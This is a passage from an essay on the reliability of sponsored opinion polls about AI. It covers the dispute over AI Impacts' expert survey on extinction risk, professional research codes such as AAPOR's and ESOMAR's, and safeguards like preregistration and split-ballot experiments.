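On regulation, the results are similar whoever pays, so sponsors probably didn't create the large majorities. The AI Policy Institute's 81% and Anthropic's 75% are close to the results of *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, which found that between 75% and 83% of people in competitive states and districts favoured a federal agency for AI. In Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 80% said protecting the public should come first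 in regulation, and 19% said promoting innovation should.

A university can also influence its results. The Maryland programme studies common ground between the parties, and it chose the policies in its survey because earlier surveys had found majority support for them in both parties. TechNet's influence is clearest in the questions it left out. It asked voters four times how concerned they were about foreign rivals or conflicting state laws, but never asked about harm from AI itself.

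### The dispute over AI Impacts' expert survey

Critics raised similar doubts about AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The researchers' median estimate of a 5% chance of human extinction or disempowerment made headlines. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* points out that AI Impacts had received money from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that regards AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the movement's campaigns, said some in the field were uncomfortable with its focus on extinction.

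Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part after reading the questions. Some questions told respondents to assume that somebody would build machines that could outperform people at every task, and he argued that almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face objected that the survey had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

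Katja Grace, the lead researcher, replied that at least one survey should ask whether AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, though it shouldn't leave out other concerns. She pointed out that she had written a detailed case against expecting AI to destroy humanity, and said her colleagues' views were more varied than people thought. AI Impacts had also invited more researchers and added conferences in response to earlier criticism.

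The funding explains why people looked for bias, but the objections to the wording and the sample would be just as strong if Google had paid for the survey. Dietterich goes too far in suggesting that almost any result would have been alarming, since a median estimate of one in a million would have embarrassed anyone campaigning about extinction. His refusal to take part points to a more serious problem with who responded. About 14% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited took part, and if the questions put off sceptics more than others, the survey overstated concern. Some researchers stayed away for other reasons, including Mitchell, who said she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work.

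AI Impacts' other work gives Grace's defence some support. The group reported that the public rated its irrelevant argument about music highly, which does little to help anyone who wants to cite public opinion as a warning. The Seismic Foundation likewise published a message test in which extinction, the danger that motivates many of its allies, came last.

### What the professional rules require

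Suppose Ruth, the invented librarian, receives a "National AI Safety Survey" by email. It asks whether she is worried about AI, whether Congress should act, and finally whether she would like to give $25, $50 or $100. The organisation may never count her first two answers. In *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) forbids its members to engage in sales, fundraising or political campaigning "under the guise of conducting research".

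The code also requires members who publish a result to name the sponsor, the original funder if different, and whoever conducted the research. They must also give the exact wording of the questions and any earlier material that might have influenced the answers. TechNet published its whole questionnaire, so outsiders can see what came before the question that produced the 71% figure. The Institute for Family Studies published its wording, but its press release omits the sample size and interview dates and offers the full methodology only on request. AAPOR wants such details to be available as soon as the results are.

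Respondents have less right than readers to know who is paying for a survey. Researchers may not lie to respondents about this, but may decline to tell them if knowing could bias their answers.

ICC/ESOMAR (2025), the code of the International Chamber of Commerce and a worldwide association of researchers, separates research from persuasion more sharply. It defines "non-research activity" as direct action to change the attitudes, opinions or actions of people whose personal data the organisation has collected or analysed. Researchers must tell people about any such activity before collecting data, and get separate consent for it. By this definition, "whycare" engages in non-research activity even though Samin's team learns from it. A researcher who followed the code would tell visitors, before they typed in an age, that the chatbot would use it to persuade them. ISO's *Market, opinion and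 social research, including insights and data analytics* (2026), an international standard for research companies, excludes activities such as direct marketing.

ESOMAR's code also makes researchers and clients responsible for avoiding "undue selectivity" when they publish. But it requires researchers to declare conflicts of interest only to the client, and in a sponsored poll the client is usually the one with the conflict. Enforcement is also limited, since AAPOR's code binds only its members, and a campaign group or chatbot maker doesn't have to join.

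### Safeguards and what they leave open

Preregistration means publishing the questions, sample size, stopping point and planned analysis before collecting any data. It would stop a group from ending a test when the results look good or choosing the best of several outcomes afterwards, or at least make this visible. Samin's groups could announce, for example, that they would report the average concern of the next 1,000 visitors a week after their visit, counting those who didn't reply. But a group can preregister a loaded question, and a public plan doesn't force anyone to publish a disappointing result, though it lets others notice that the result is missing.

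Publishing the full questionnaire lets readers spot loaded wording and a leading question order, but most people will see TechNet's headline figure without reading the eight statements. Readers also can't tell from the questionnaire how many earlier polls the sponsor decided not to release.

Independent fieldwork, in which an outside company finds the respondents and collects their answers, makes it harder for a sponsor to pick sympathetic people or invent results. But the sponsor can still choose the question. YouGov and Morning Consult are both established polling companies, yet their clients got opposite headlines.

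Opponents can also design a poll together. Fox News hires a Democratic and a Republican firm to run its polls jointly, so each can object to wording that favours the other party. This helps with questions about Trump, but the parties are less clearly divided on AI, so both firms might share assumptions about it. The team designing an AI poll would need to include someone who expects superintelligence to be catastrophic and someone who thinks that fear is absurd.

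The Program for Public Consultation balances the arguments instead. In the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five proposals for domestic rules. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) published the questionnaire with sources for its briefing, so readers can judge the balance. Somebody still has to select the arguments, though, and people who have just studied a briefing may no longer think like the rest of the public.

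The Institute for Family Studies and TechNet could have agreed on a split-ballot experiment about preemption. It would ask half the voters whether Congress should block state AI laws if it also passed national rules, and the other half whether Congress should block them without passing national rules. Both groups could answer "don't know". The experiment would have shown how much of the sponsors' disagreement came from what each of their original questions left out. Neither sponsor had much reason to pay for it, since each already had a poll in which three-quarters of those who took a side agreed with the sponsor.
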